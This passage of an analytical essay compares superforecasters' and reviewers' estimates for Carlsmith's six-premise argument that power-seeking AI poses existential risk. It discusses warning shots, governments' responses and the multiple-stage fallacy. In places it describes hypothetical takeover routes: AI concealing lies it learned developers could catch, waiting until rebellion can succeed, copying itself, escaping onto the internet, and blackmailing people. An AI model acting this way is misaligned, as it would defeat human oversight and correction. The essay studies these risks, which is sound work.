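All of this assumes that the reviewers answered each premise as if the earlier ones were true, but some may not have. One AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% for the argument as a whole. If the expert's six answers were conditional probabilities, they would multiply to about 0.007%. The 5% total makes more sense if the last three numbers were overall probabilities that already included doubts about the earlier premises.

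If many people had answered this way, the estimates for the later premises would be too low, because the same scepticism about AI's arrival or alignment would count twice. The effect could be large. If the team's 25% for High-Impact Failures was its overall probability of such failures, dividing it by the 41.8% for the first three premises gives a conditional probability of 60%, close to Carlsmith's 65%. If the 5% for Disempowerment was also an overall probability, dividing it by 25% gives 20%, which is half of Carlsmith's 40% instead of an eighth.

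That is an extreme case, and there is evidence against it. At least ten of the 21 solo reviewers gave a total equal to the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding, so they evidently meant the numbers to be multiplied. The team's 40% for Catastrophe cannot be an overall probability either, because it is higher than the 5% for Disempowerment, which has to happen first. Misreading probably makes the later premises look somewhat more doubtful than the reviewers thought they were. But on the team's figures, Disempowerment would remain well below Carlsmith's estimate even if everyone had misread it.

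### What changed between the solo and team rounds

Between September 2022 and May 2023, all six medians moved further from Carlsmith's figures. The product of the first three rose from 28.7% to 41.8%, and the product of the last three fell from 3.1% to 0.5%. The median for Disempowerment changed the most proportionally, falling from 13.5% to 5%.

The team had grown from 21 forecasters to 33, so the lower Disempowerment median does not show that discussion persuaded the superforecasters that humans would keep control. With 33 forecasters, the median is the 17th answer in order. Nine of the original 21 had already put Disempowerment at 5% or less, so if eight of the 12 newcomers did the same, the median could have dropped to 5% without any reviewer changing their mind. Eight newcomers who gave Timelines 80% or more could also have raised that median. Good Judgment's team figures do not include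 individual forecasts, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of persuasion from that of new membership.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two rounds, and both are plausible reasons for expecting APS systems sooner. They explain less of the fall in Disempowerment, unless the alarm that followed made some forecasters think governments would take the danger more seriously.

The median for Catastrophe may have fallen from 76.5% to 40% without a dramatic change of opinion. In the solo round, nine reviewers gave this premise 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four were in between. The 76.5% was the midpoint between two of those four answers. When a group is split like this, a few people changing sides, or a few newcomers joining one side, can move the median a long way. Nobody in the solo round answered between 20% and 50%, so the final 40% may be a poor description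 of what any large part of the team believed.

The median for High-Impact Failures changed less, from 30% to 25%. The medians for this premise and Disempowerment were already far below Carlsmith's figures before the reviewers talked to one another, so the main disagreement did not start in the team's discussions, though group pressure may have strengthened it later.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly after seeing the results. In his 2023 post, he writes that the reviews' arguments had not moved him much so far, and that he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' bare numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he accepted that if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view, lower ones had to make him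 less confident, although the change could be small if he had expected low numbers.

He also acknowledged that the written arguments might not capture all of the forecasters' reasoning. Both sides may know about the same considerations, such as warning shots, regulation and competition between companies, but weigh them differently. Good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in this weighing, which is harder to explain in a review than the considerations themselves.

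## The low figures for damage and disempowerment

The Good Judgment team may have given low figures for High-Impact Failures (25%) and Disempowerment (5%) because they thought people might keep dangerous systems off the market or stop them before the harm became permanent. They may also have thought the systems might be too weak to overpower humanity or have no reason to try.

### What reviewers would write in each case

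A reviewer who trusts people to prevent or limit harm should mention engineers who catch bad behaviour in testing, companies that fear lawsuits, and governments that ban a product after an accident. They would expect a stronger response to greater damage. If they learned that governments had ignored several small AI disasters, they should raise their estimate a lot.

A reviewer who thinks AI will be too weak should write about laboratories, chip factories, electricity and the years left before 2070. News about governments would hardly change their view, but they should worry more if robots learned to run a chip factory without human staff.

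Doubts about motive are harder to assign to a single premise. The Disempowerment premise already assumes that AI systems seek power, so a reviewer can't object there that they wouldn't. A reviewer could still argue that the systems would seek only a little power, or would not use certain means to get it. Carlsmith allows for this, since developers might, for example, train a system not to harm people directly but leave it willing to seek power in other ways.

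In practice these explanations overlap. Someone who expects defensive AI to beat hostile AI is making a prediction about technology, but is also trusting people to build the defences and use them in time. According to Carlsmith's summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report in 2021, suggested separating out warning shots explicitly. A separate premise for them would have made it easier to distinguish trust in people from doubts about AI.

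### How Carlsmith expects correction to work

Carlsmith worries about systems that do well in tests and are hard to resist using. He does not expect anyone to deliberately release a system that is plainly useless or disobedient. In his analogy, scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than any human and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and help clients win elections, but they would seize power if that brought them more food. At first the scientists keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic breaks out, or a rival starts using the chimpanzees, and the pressure to give them more influence grows.

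Each release may add only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. If 100 companies each released a system with an independent 1% chance of serious failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Carlsmith also finds a reason for optimism in drug companies, which can gain a lot by reaching the market first but have not abandoned safety to do so, possibly because customers, regulators and courts would punish them.

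After release, people may still notice that a system is misbehaving and stop it. Stopping it is easy if a laboratory sees that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and much harder if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Weak systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where people will notice. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots if alignment is a problem, and hopes they come early, while there is time to learn from them.

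A failure that people contain may also lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or sign treaties, and a frightening enough failure might bring a worldwide ban that would have seemed impossible before. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that failures will grow steadily worse, some of them very harmful, and that people will contain them all. He mentions chemical weapons as a possible precedent, because he believes armies used them less in the Second World War than in the First.

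But noticing a problem does not solve it, and a quick repair may only hide it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, and the training may even teach it which lies those are. If open misbehaviour becomes rarer as systems improve, developers may conclude that earlier systems misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough, and that the problem is now fixed. Careless developers may also ignore the warnings.

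### How small failures could grow

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on one AI system leaping ahead of everyone else. He also lists many obstacles that a power-seeking system would face. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best organisations with the best technology. Some science requires physical experiments, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large building projects are hard to hide. A reviewer who doubted AI's power would make the same points, and Carlsmith had them in mind when he chose 40%.

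A system might get round some of these obstacles by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, or by taking over factories and vehicles that already run without human labour. Carlsmith thinks it might also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

He describes several ways correction could fail. If AI improves very quickly, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research, people will have less time to learn from each failure. Safe systems may also cost more or do less than unsafe ones, which researchers call an alignment tax. Anyone who used only safe systems to defend against misaligned ones would then be at a disadvantage.

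Some failures could also set off others. A misaligned system with long-term aims may behave well for years after release because open rebellion would not succeed. If other systems then disrupt society badly enough, rebellion may become worth the risk. This could happen without the systems conspiring. A forecaster who treats each failure as a separate accident with the same chance of containment would miss this danger.

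People might also decide that correcting a system would do too much harm. If a system had made too many copies of itself for people to destroy them all, removing it might require shutting down the internet. Carlsmith thinks humans might then share power with it for a while. But he doubts the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term aims would still have reasons to increase its power.

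### What the superforecasters' answers reveal

Good Judgment published 17 of the 21 superforecasters' solo reviews. This comparison uses the reviewers' numbers, not the reviews themselves, so it cannot establish what any reviewer had in mind.

Some reviewers differed sharply on High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. AI expert 6 gave the two premises 2% and 50%, and AI expert 10 gave them about 0.05% and 29%. Both considered a trillion dollars of damage very unlikely but thought humanity might well lose control if it happened. Non-expert 3 gave the same premises 60% and 1%, and AI expert 1 gave them 37.5% and 0.1%. These two thought expensive failures quite possible but very unlikely to end in a takeover.

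Trust in people and doubts about AI's power could explain these figures equally well. AI experts 6 and 10 may have trusted people to prevent damage, and the other two may have trusted people to contain it. But if AI expert 6 instead expected AI to be weak, a trillion dollars of damage would show that it was not, and 50% might then be a sensible estimate. Non-expert 3 may have expected governments to act after a disaster, or may have thought that AI could crash markets but not defeat armies.

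Fourteen of the 21 reviewers gave High-Impact Failures a probability above 10%, and nine of those 14 did the same for Disempowerment.

The team's answer to another question is better evidence. Good Judgment asked the team to suppose that AGI exists by 2070 and to estimate the chance that, by 2200, loss of control over it would make humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports a median of 6%. The team gave the whole six-premise argument a probability of 1% by 2070. Dividing that by its 80% estimate for the Timelines premise gives about 1.25% if APS systems become feasible.

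More capable AI and another 130 years therefore seem to raise the estimate almost fivefold. The comparison is rough, because it divides one median by another and the questions are worded differently. But such an increase would be surprising if the team simply trusted people to stop any misaligned system, however capable, for as long as necessary. Its low estimate for 2070 seems to come partly from doubts about how powerful AI will be by then or how much it could do in the time. Those doubts cannot be the whole explanation, since the team still saw a 94% chance of avoiding this outcome with AGI and more than a century for things to go wrong.

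### What the other reviewers wrote

The reasons given by the people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy show how someone can arrive at a low figure, although these reviewers were not chosen as superforecasters. The table gives the estimates in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with Carlsmith's for comparison. The fourth column is the product of High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. The table omits Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because he combined the later premises.

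| Reviewer | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Both | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 98% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Below 1% | Far below 0.1% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 70% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 50% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 75% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 95% |
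| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 98% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | No answer |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 95% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 98% |

The software engineer gave Disempowerment 90% but was optimistic that warning shots and feedback loops would prevent a trillion dollars of damage. The engineer's combined figure was 9%, lower than Aschenbrenner's 13%, although Aschenbrenner gave Disempowerment only 20%. The Good Judgment team's medians multiply to 1.25%, which is lower than every reviewer's combined figure except those of Thorstad and the computer scientist.

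Six reviewers had combined figures below Carlsmith's, for different reasons. The software engineer and Aschenbrenner relied mainly on correction. The engineer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. The computer scientist pointed out that human misuse of AI could also provide warnings and provoke a response. Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding very damaging failures.

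Thorstad and Garfinkel were unconvinced by the report's case that AI systems with faulty objectives would tend to seek power. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. Thorstad also doubted that a loss of control would be permanent, so he could accept that humans might lose control to AI for a time and still give Disempowerment a very low figure.

In his review, which Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's replies, Garfinkel wrote that the report's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part. He remained more optimistic than Carlsmith overall, but the discussion had made him less confident that people would avoid using such systems.

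None of the six is recorded as basing a low figure mainly on AI being too weak. The tournament's teams, by contrast, often argued that killing billions of people would be too hard. This may be because the two groups were asked different questions, since AI could disempower humanity without killing anyone. Levinstein, who was more worried than Carlsmith, did want more attention paid to the advantages humans have besides intelligence.

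The most worried reviewers had little faith that society would correct problems with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that useful warnings might never come and that society would respond poorly if they did. Eli Lifland, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, thought the report underestimated the danger of having many developers. He suggested asking what would have to go right to avoid a catastrophe, as well as how one might happen.

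### Competition among AI systems

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made a detailed case for correction in his review, which Open Philanthropy published. He accepted Carlsmith's 65% for High-Impact Failures but halved the 40% for Disempowerment.

Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that competition keeps them in check. His examples were Amazon and China, which has 1.4 billion people and a vast military. He argued that a misaligned APS system would arrive in a world full of other AI, including narrow programs built to stop hackers. If it began to cause havoc, a navy could block shipments of chips to it or fire missiles at its data centres. He thought humanity would be in real trouble only if one system suddenly got far ahead of the others, or if many systems kept up the same deception for years.

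In his replies, Carlsmith asked Aschenbrenner to imagine several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be too evenly matched to conquer one another and still be able to overpower humans. Competition protects people only if human institutions, with the tools they control, are still serious competitors.

Carlsmith saw two ways for humans to remain competitive with misaligned AI systems. Ideally, they would build aligned systems that were just as capable. If they couldn't, they would have to rely on other advantages, such as defensive software, control of chips and existing armies. He expected those advantages to be temporary at best if AI kept improving.

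He also doubted some of Aschenbrenner's defences. People who set one misaligned system against another would first have to control the one on their side, and they would be tempted to give it more freedom and resources so that it would win. Cutting off chips might come too late, because training takes most of the computing power and a finished system could be dangerous with much less.

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way, particularly if rival armies had designed theirs to fight each other. Carlsmith thought the failures could have an obvious common cause, since everyone who builds APS systems will build misaligned ones if nobody knows how to align them. The systems would not have to plan a takeover together, and people would not have to give them control of the armed forces. A system might escape onto the internet, start making money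 in secret and become another problem that the world never fully fixes.

Carlsmith has the stronger argument about competition, since a balance of power among AI systems does not by itself protect humans. But his case assumes that systems able to plan and understand power will outperform narrower tools at tasks such as research, persuasion and hacking. He called this assumption highly plausible but not guaranteed, and said he would take great comfort if it proved false. The dispute about society's defences therefore depends partly on which kind of AI works best.

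### Whether governments would act

Aschenbrenner thought modern societies were, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, authorities suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over extremely rare side effects. In 2020, no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although he thought such trials could have made one available months earlier. He expected the same caution to lead governments to shut down AI systems that started to go wrong. Carlsmith found this somewhat reassuring, but cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as a counterexample.

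*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Covid-19. Soares argues that the pandemic was a warning shot about biological risks, and that the world's response fell short of what managing future catastrophes would take. He considers the replies that AI may need a different kind of government action, and that the response may depend on the seniority of the officials who call for a sensible one.

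Aschenbrenner and Soares could both be right about the pandemic. Regulators were strict about a particular vaccine that they had the power to suspend. No single decision like that will prevent the next pandemic, and nobody in particular is blamed for poor preparation. If investigators could trace a disaster to one company's AI, governments might be as strict as they were with the vaccine. A gradual loss of control to many systems would be more like poor preparation for a pandemic. Carlsmith accepts that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to attribute than harm from climate change. A very low figure for Disempowerment is therefore easier to defend if failures are few and dramatic than if they are slow and scattered.

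Soares also doubted that useful warnings would be common, because only a narrow range of abilities would let a system do enormous damage and still lose. Carlsmith made the same point to Aschenbrenner, who had imagined a frightening failure leading to a worldwide moratorium. But the trillion dollars in the High-Impact Failures premise is the total damage from all misaligned power-seeking before 2070, and is about 1% of the world's output in 2021. Many fairly weak systems could reach it together without any of them coming close to a takeover.

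*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives further reasons to expect failed attempts. A system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others may overestimate its abilities. One that expects its developers to change its values may act before it is ready. Both possibilities make warnings more likely, but Soares's doubt about what governments would do with them remains.

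Soares put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's 5% is too large to come only from how they calculated their figures. When Carlsmith asked how Soares's numbers would change if AGI arrived after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

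Carlsmith's 40% lies between these positions. He thought a world with a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI would be in serious trouble but might still bring the problem under control. The history of other technologies has examples on both sides and doesn't justify a figure as precise as 5% or 95%.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

The team's 40% for Catastrophe raises a different issue, because it may reflect the forecasters' values or how they read the question.

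Some forecasters may have expected AI to create a good future. Aschenbrenner, who gave this premise 50%, argued that people would fight hard against AI with terrible aims and probably win. An AI that did take over would therefore be more likely to have aims that were only slightly wrong, such as maximising economic output while neglecting opera. He thought such a takeover would usually be more like a victory for a political party one dislikes than a Nazi conquest. He also thought AI might have better values than humans, since evolution, though a crude process, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality.

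Carlsmith replied that any loss of control would probably happen because humans could not keep it, rather than because they were relaxed about AI with nearly acceptable aims. He also suspected that few sets of aims would lead to a future people would value if a very powerful system pursued them to the limit. Aims unrelated to what humans care about could lead to a bad future even if they were not evil. Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct them. In the report's example, an AI programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became cleverer.

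The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. If the AI systems in charge were conscious and happy, someone who values their happiness might see much good in a world humans no longer controlled. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but thinks people should choose to do so knowingly. Tarsney thought that in some of these futures, humans should have given AI power but had refused.

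Forecasters may also have imagined different outcomes. Garfinkel was unsure what counted as "permanent disempowerment", and asked about Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world dominated by computer emulations of human brains. Carlsmith replied that he tended to count such emulations as human. He called it a borderline case if AI gained power through voluntary trades but most people would have rejected the result on reflection. He also counted as disempowerment worlds where nobody persecutes humans but they lack the resources to pursue their aims, especially in space. A forecaster who imagines humans living comfortably under AI will probably give Catastrophe a lower figure than one who imagines them oppressed.

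The term "existential catastrophe" can also be misread. Someone who took it to mean extinction would estimate the probability that an AI that had taken over would kill everyone. Carlsmith suspected that the anonymous computer scientist, who gave the premise a probability far below 0.1%, had misinterpreted the premise. Even Ord's definition does not settle every case, because he deliberately left open how to measure humanity's potential. Suppose that AI rulers could create a wonderful future but almost certainly will not. Humanity has kept its potential if that means the best future still possible, but has lost nearly all of it if that means the future people can realistically expect.

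How a reviewer interprets this premise can also affect their estimate for the one before it. Aschenbrenner's 20% for Disempowerment covered mostly catastrophic cases. He wrote that if he had included milder cases in Disempowerment, he would have given Catastrophe less than 50%. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree less about whether humans would lose control than their estimates of 20% and 40% suggest.

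The dispute over values has only a modest effect on the product of the superforecasters' six medians. Replacing their 40% for Catastrophe with Carlsmith's 95% would raise that product from about 0.2% to 0.5%, while replacing their 5% for Disempowerment with his 40% would raise it to about 1.7%.

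## Multiplied premises against direct estimates

Multiplying the Good Judgment team's six medians gives a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but the team's median for the whole argument was 1%. Critics of Carlsmith's method had warned of this kind of discrepancy because they think splitting a danger into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. If they are right, the superforecasters' low figures for the later premises could partly reflect the question format.

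### Why a long chain may give too low an answer

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination to illustrate the problem. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about a 2% chance that he would win. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but Trump's chance on prediction markets was 74%.

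Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. First, they don't fully assume success at the earlier stages when estimating the later ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, which should raise the remaining estimates, but people adjust less when they imagine such a success than when they see it. Second, they overlook other routes to the same result. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities. To match the markets, Silver would have needed something like 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in 2015.

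In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applied this objection to the six premises. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came more from the format than from the evidence. He also argued that if the first few steps come true, a common cause is probably making the later ones likely too. Carlsmith suggested very rapid AI progress and generally incompetent institutions as candidates. Soares's own estimate was lower with six premises (69%) than with three (77%), even though he was on guard against the bias.

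Lifland's version of the objection is that the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system or set of systems will disempower humanity. He would rather ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody anywhere will release such a system. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the later premises may be correct even though they feel overconfident. His own probabilities for the six premises, none below 65%, multiply to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, including the misuse of obedient AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

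### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith accepted that his format could bias people, but not that forecasters should stop dividing arguments into steps. Some predictions require several unlikely things to happen, such as his example of someone winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster who makes a single overall guess can easily overlook how much such a prediction requires.

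He also doubted that he had missed many other routes to catastrophe. Almost any scenario in which power-seeking AI ruins humanity's future involves enormous damage and a loss of control, so it would satisfy the last three premises. Exceptions to Incentives or Alignment Difficulty are more likely. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or developers might fail at alignment even though it was easy. Carlsmith did not think such cases made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his total would only double, to about 10%.

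To reduce the effect of the format, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He kept 65% for the feasibility of APS systems, gave 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that are tempting to deploy, and gave 20% to deployed systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. He also reworded the premises as reassuring claims, such as that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

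This agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his answers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six steps. Soares thought the shorter version helped somewhat, but the reassuring version did not. In the reassuring version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of the claims is true, so moderate answers to six claims raise humanity's chances to as much as 63 in 64. He proposed instead listing things that must all go right. For example, he supposed that survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give humanity only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions were met.

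A forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, discusses the opposite bias, in which listing possible routes to an outcome makes it look too likely. If a writer describes six independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and a reader gives each a modest-sounding 10%, the chance that at least one happens is 47%. Moderate estimates can therefore produce a high or a low total, depending on whether the list contains alternatives or requirements.

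A preference for moderate probabilities cannot explain the superforecasters' low totals. Answering 50% to all six premises gives 1.6%, but at least 15 of the 21 solo reviewers put the whole argument below 1%. They were also willing to give extreme numbers, since about a third of their answers to individual premises were either 5% or lower or 95% or higher. They may still not have fully assumed that the earlier premises were true when estimating the later ones. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project and recalled that its top forecasters used the method of multiplying premises all the time. The method evidently did not stop them from doing well on short-run questions, but they got feedback on those questions that they cannot get on this one.

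### Why multiplying medians can mislead

The product of the group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products, even if every forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose three people assess two premises. The first gives them 80% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 80%, and the third gives 80% to both. The median for each premise is 80%, so the medians multiply to 64%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 16%, 16% and 64%, with a median of 16%. If the third person instead gives 20% to both premises, the medians multiply to 4%, while the median of the products is still 16%.

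Something similar happened in the solo round. The premise medians multiply to 0.9%, three times the median overall estimate of 0.3%, whereas the objection to long chains implies that the product should be lower. Eighteen reviewers gave an overall estimate. Multiplying each of these reviewers' own six answers gives products with a median of 0.2%, close to the 0.3%. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from taking a separate median at each premise.

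In the team round, the premise medians multiply to about a fifth of the overall estimate. This looks more like the bias that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but the example of the three forecasters shows that taking medians can by itself create a gap in this direction. Without the team members' individual forecasts, nobody can tell how much of the fivefold difference comes from the medians rather than from members whose overall estimates were higher than the product of their own premise estimates.

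### Reviewers whose answers conflict

The solo reviewers disagreed widely about the total. Thirteen of the 18 single-number estimates were below 1%, and the other five were between 5% and 15%, at least as high as Carlsmith's in 2021. The median was 0.3%, but the mean was 2.6%, roughly ten times the median, almost entirely because of those five estimates.

For 13 of the 18 reviewers, the stated total is practically the same as the product of the six answers. Those reviewers may have multiplied their answers and submitted the result, so the match doesn't show that multiplication caused no bias. The five totals that differ from the product are more informative.

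| Reviewer | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Four of the five stated a total above their product, as we would expect if the objection were right. AI expert 10's mismatch may mean little, though, because this reviewer answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. Multiplying the averaged answers can give a different result from averaging the two products.

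AI expert 9 gave the six premises 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%, but gave a total of 15%. These answers are inconsistent, because the chance that all six premises are true can't exceed the 10% given to the last one, whether that figure is conditional on the other premises or an overall probability. The expert may have included other routes to catastrophe in the total, or trusted an overall impression more than the separate answers.

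If 15% was the expert's real view, the answers for the last two premises, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, must be too low. They multiply to 1.5%, so the total would be 1.5% even if the first four premises were certain. To reach 15% with the first four left as they are, the last two would have to multiply to about 55%. It could therefore be badly wrong to infer from this reviewer's low figure for Disempowerment that they trusted human correction.

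Non-expert 6 differs in the other direction, with a stated total lower than the product of the premises. This reviewer gave 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20% and 99%, which multiply to 16%, but stated a total of 12%. Lowering Disempowerment from 20% to 15% would remove the difference. Multiplying the premises did not make this reviewer's estimate too low, and the reviewer, who answered 100% twice, showed no reluctance to sound confident.

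Non-expert 10, a reviewer left out of the 18, gave two totals, "20% or around 0%". This reviewer's answers on the six premises multiply to about 0.0002%, which fits only the second total.

### The questions about AGI

The AGI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned alongside the reviews provide another estimate. The team gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 6% chance of extinction or a drastically curtailed future by 2200 if people lose control of that AGI. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%.

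The 2.4% figure is about 12 times the product of the six premise medians and more than twice the team's direct estimate of 1%. If Soares's objection is right, a shorter chain should give a higher figure, but the questions also differ in scope. The 2.4% allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and doesn't require strong incentives, especially difficult alignment or a trillion dollars of damage. However, it excludes AGI that arrives after 2070 and catastrophes caused by weaker systems. The same person could therefore sincerely estimate both 1% and 2.4%.

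The team seems to expect the danger much later if we use the 0.2% product instead of the 1% direct estimate. Suppose every AI catastrophe before 2070 would involve AGI. An overall risk of 1% by 2070 then means a risk of 2.5% in the 40% of futures with AGI. That leaves 3.5 of the 6 percentage points for the years from 2070 to 2200, or a little under 60% of the danger from AGI. Using 0.2% instead leaves about 5.5 points for those later years, which is over 90%.

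The team's 80% for APS systems by 2070 is harder to reconcile with its 40% for AGI, although APS systems have a lower standard to meet, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Part of the gap could arise because Timelines is only about whether APS systems will be feasible, whereas the AGI question is about whether AGI will exist. But the team gave a 90% chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, so it probably didn't expect many feasible systems to go unbuilt.

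The gap is more puzzling because the team put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 60%, 20 percentage points below its figure for APS systems by 2070. These forecasts imply that in at least a quarter of the futures where APS systems are feasible by 2070, AGI would still not exist 30 years later. That could happen if AI remained very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at much ordinary work, or if governments stopped its development. But an APS system can already plan and understand how power works, and developers would have three decades to add the missing abilities. Some forecasters may have set a low standard for APS systems, in which case the 80% overstates their confidence that AI able to overpower humanity will arrive.

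### How the conflicts affect the attribution

If the team's direct estimate of 1% and its medians for the first three premises are right, the probabilities for the last three premises must multiply to 2.4%, about ten times lower than Carlsmith's 24.7%. The team's medians for those three premises multiply to 0.5%, which is 49 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. The later premises explain the low total on either calculation, but the disagreement with Carlsmith is much smaller when calculated from the direct estimate.

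Raising the first three premises can't make the whole correction, since treating all of them as certain would raise the product only to 0.5%. Raising Disempowerment alone from 5% to 24% could. Disempowerment would then account for about a fifth of the team's reduction in the last three premises, instead of more than half, and for less of it than either High-Impact Failures or Catastrophe. The team's figures are therefore much better evidence of doubt about the last three premises together than of doubt about Disempowerment in particular.

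Replacing the team's 80% for Timelines with its 40% for AGI makes the first three premises multiply to 20.9%, almost exactly Carlsmith's 20.8%. To keep the total at 1%, the last three would then have to multiply to 4.8%, still about a fifth of his figure. So even if the 80% is far too high, the team's total is lower than Carlsmith's because of the later premises.

For the 13 solo reviewers whose totals match the product of their premises, we can multiply each reviewer's own estimates instead of multiplying medians. The median product of their first three premises is 8.4%, about two-fifths of Carlsmith's figure. For the last three, it is 1.6%, about a fifteenth of his. Eleven of the 13 were further below Carlsmith on the last three premises than on the first three, or were below him only on the last three. Doubts about the first three premises, which cover feasibility, incentives and alignment,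 lowered these reviewers' totals more than the team's medians would suggest, but still much less than doubts about the last three.

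## The 2023 collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, while Good Judgment's team was finishing its work on the six premises, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would destroy humanity and 11 who feared it might. It paid them to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The tournament had changed few minds, and some critics blamed its format, which spread people's time over dozens of questions. The follow-up, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covered only AI. Participants had to summarise their opponents' views and look for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030.

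### The participants and their estimates

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Several also had strong records on short-run forecasts, so the groups differed in more than forecasting skill. The organisers chose people for their opposing views, so the medians can't show how common either view is.

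The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics did extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. World output is now more than 80 times the $1 trillion threshold.

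This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's, so the collaboration's estimates are more comparable with the tournament's extinction forecasts than with the six-premise totals. If AI took all power from humans but kept a few million alive in a growing economy, the outcome would not count. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. The organisers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, but had struggled to find a good way to judge whether humanity had lost its long-term potential.

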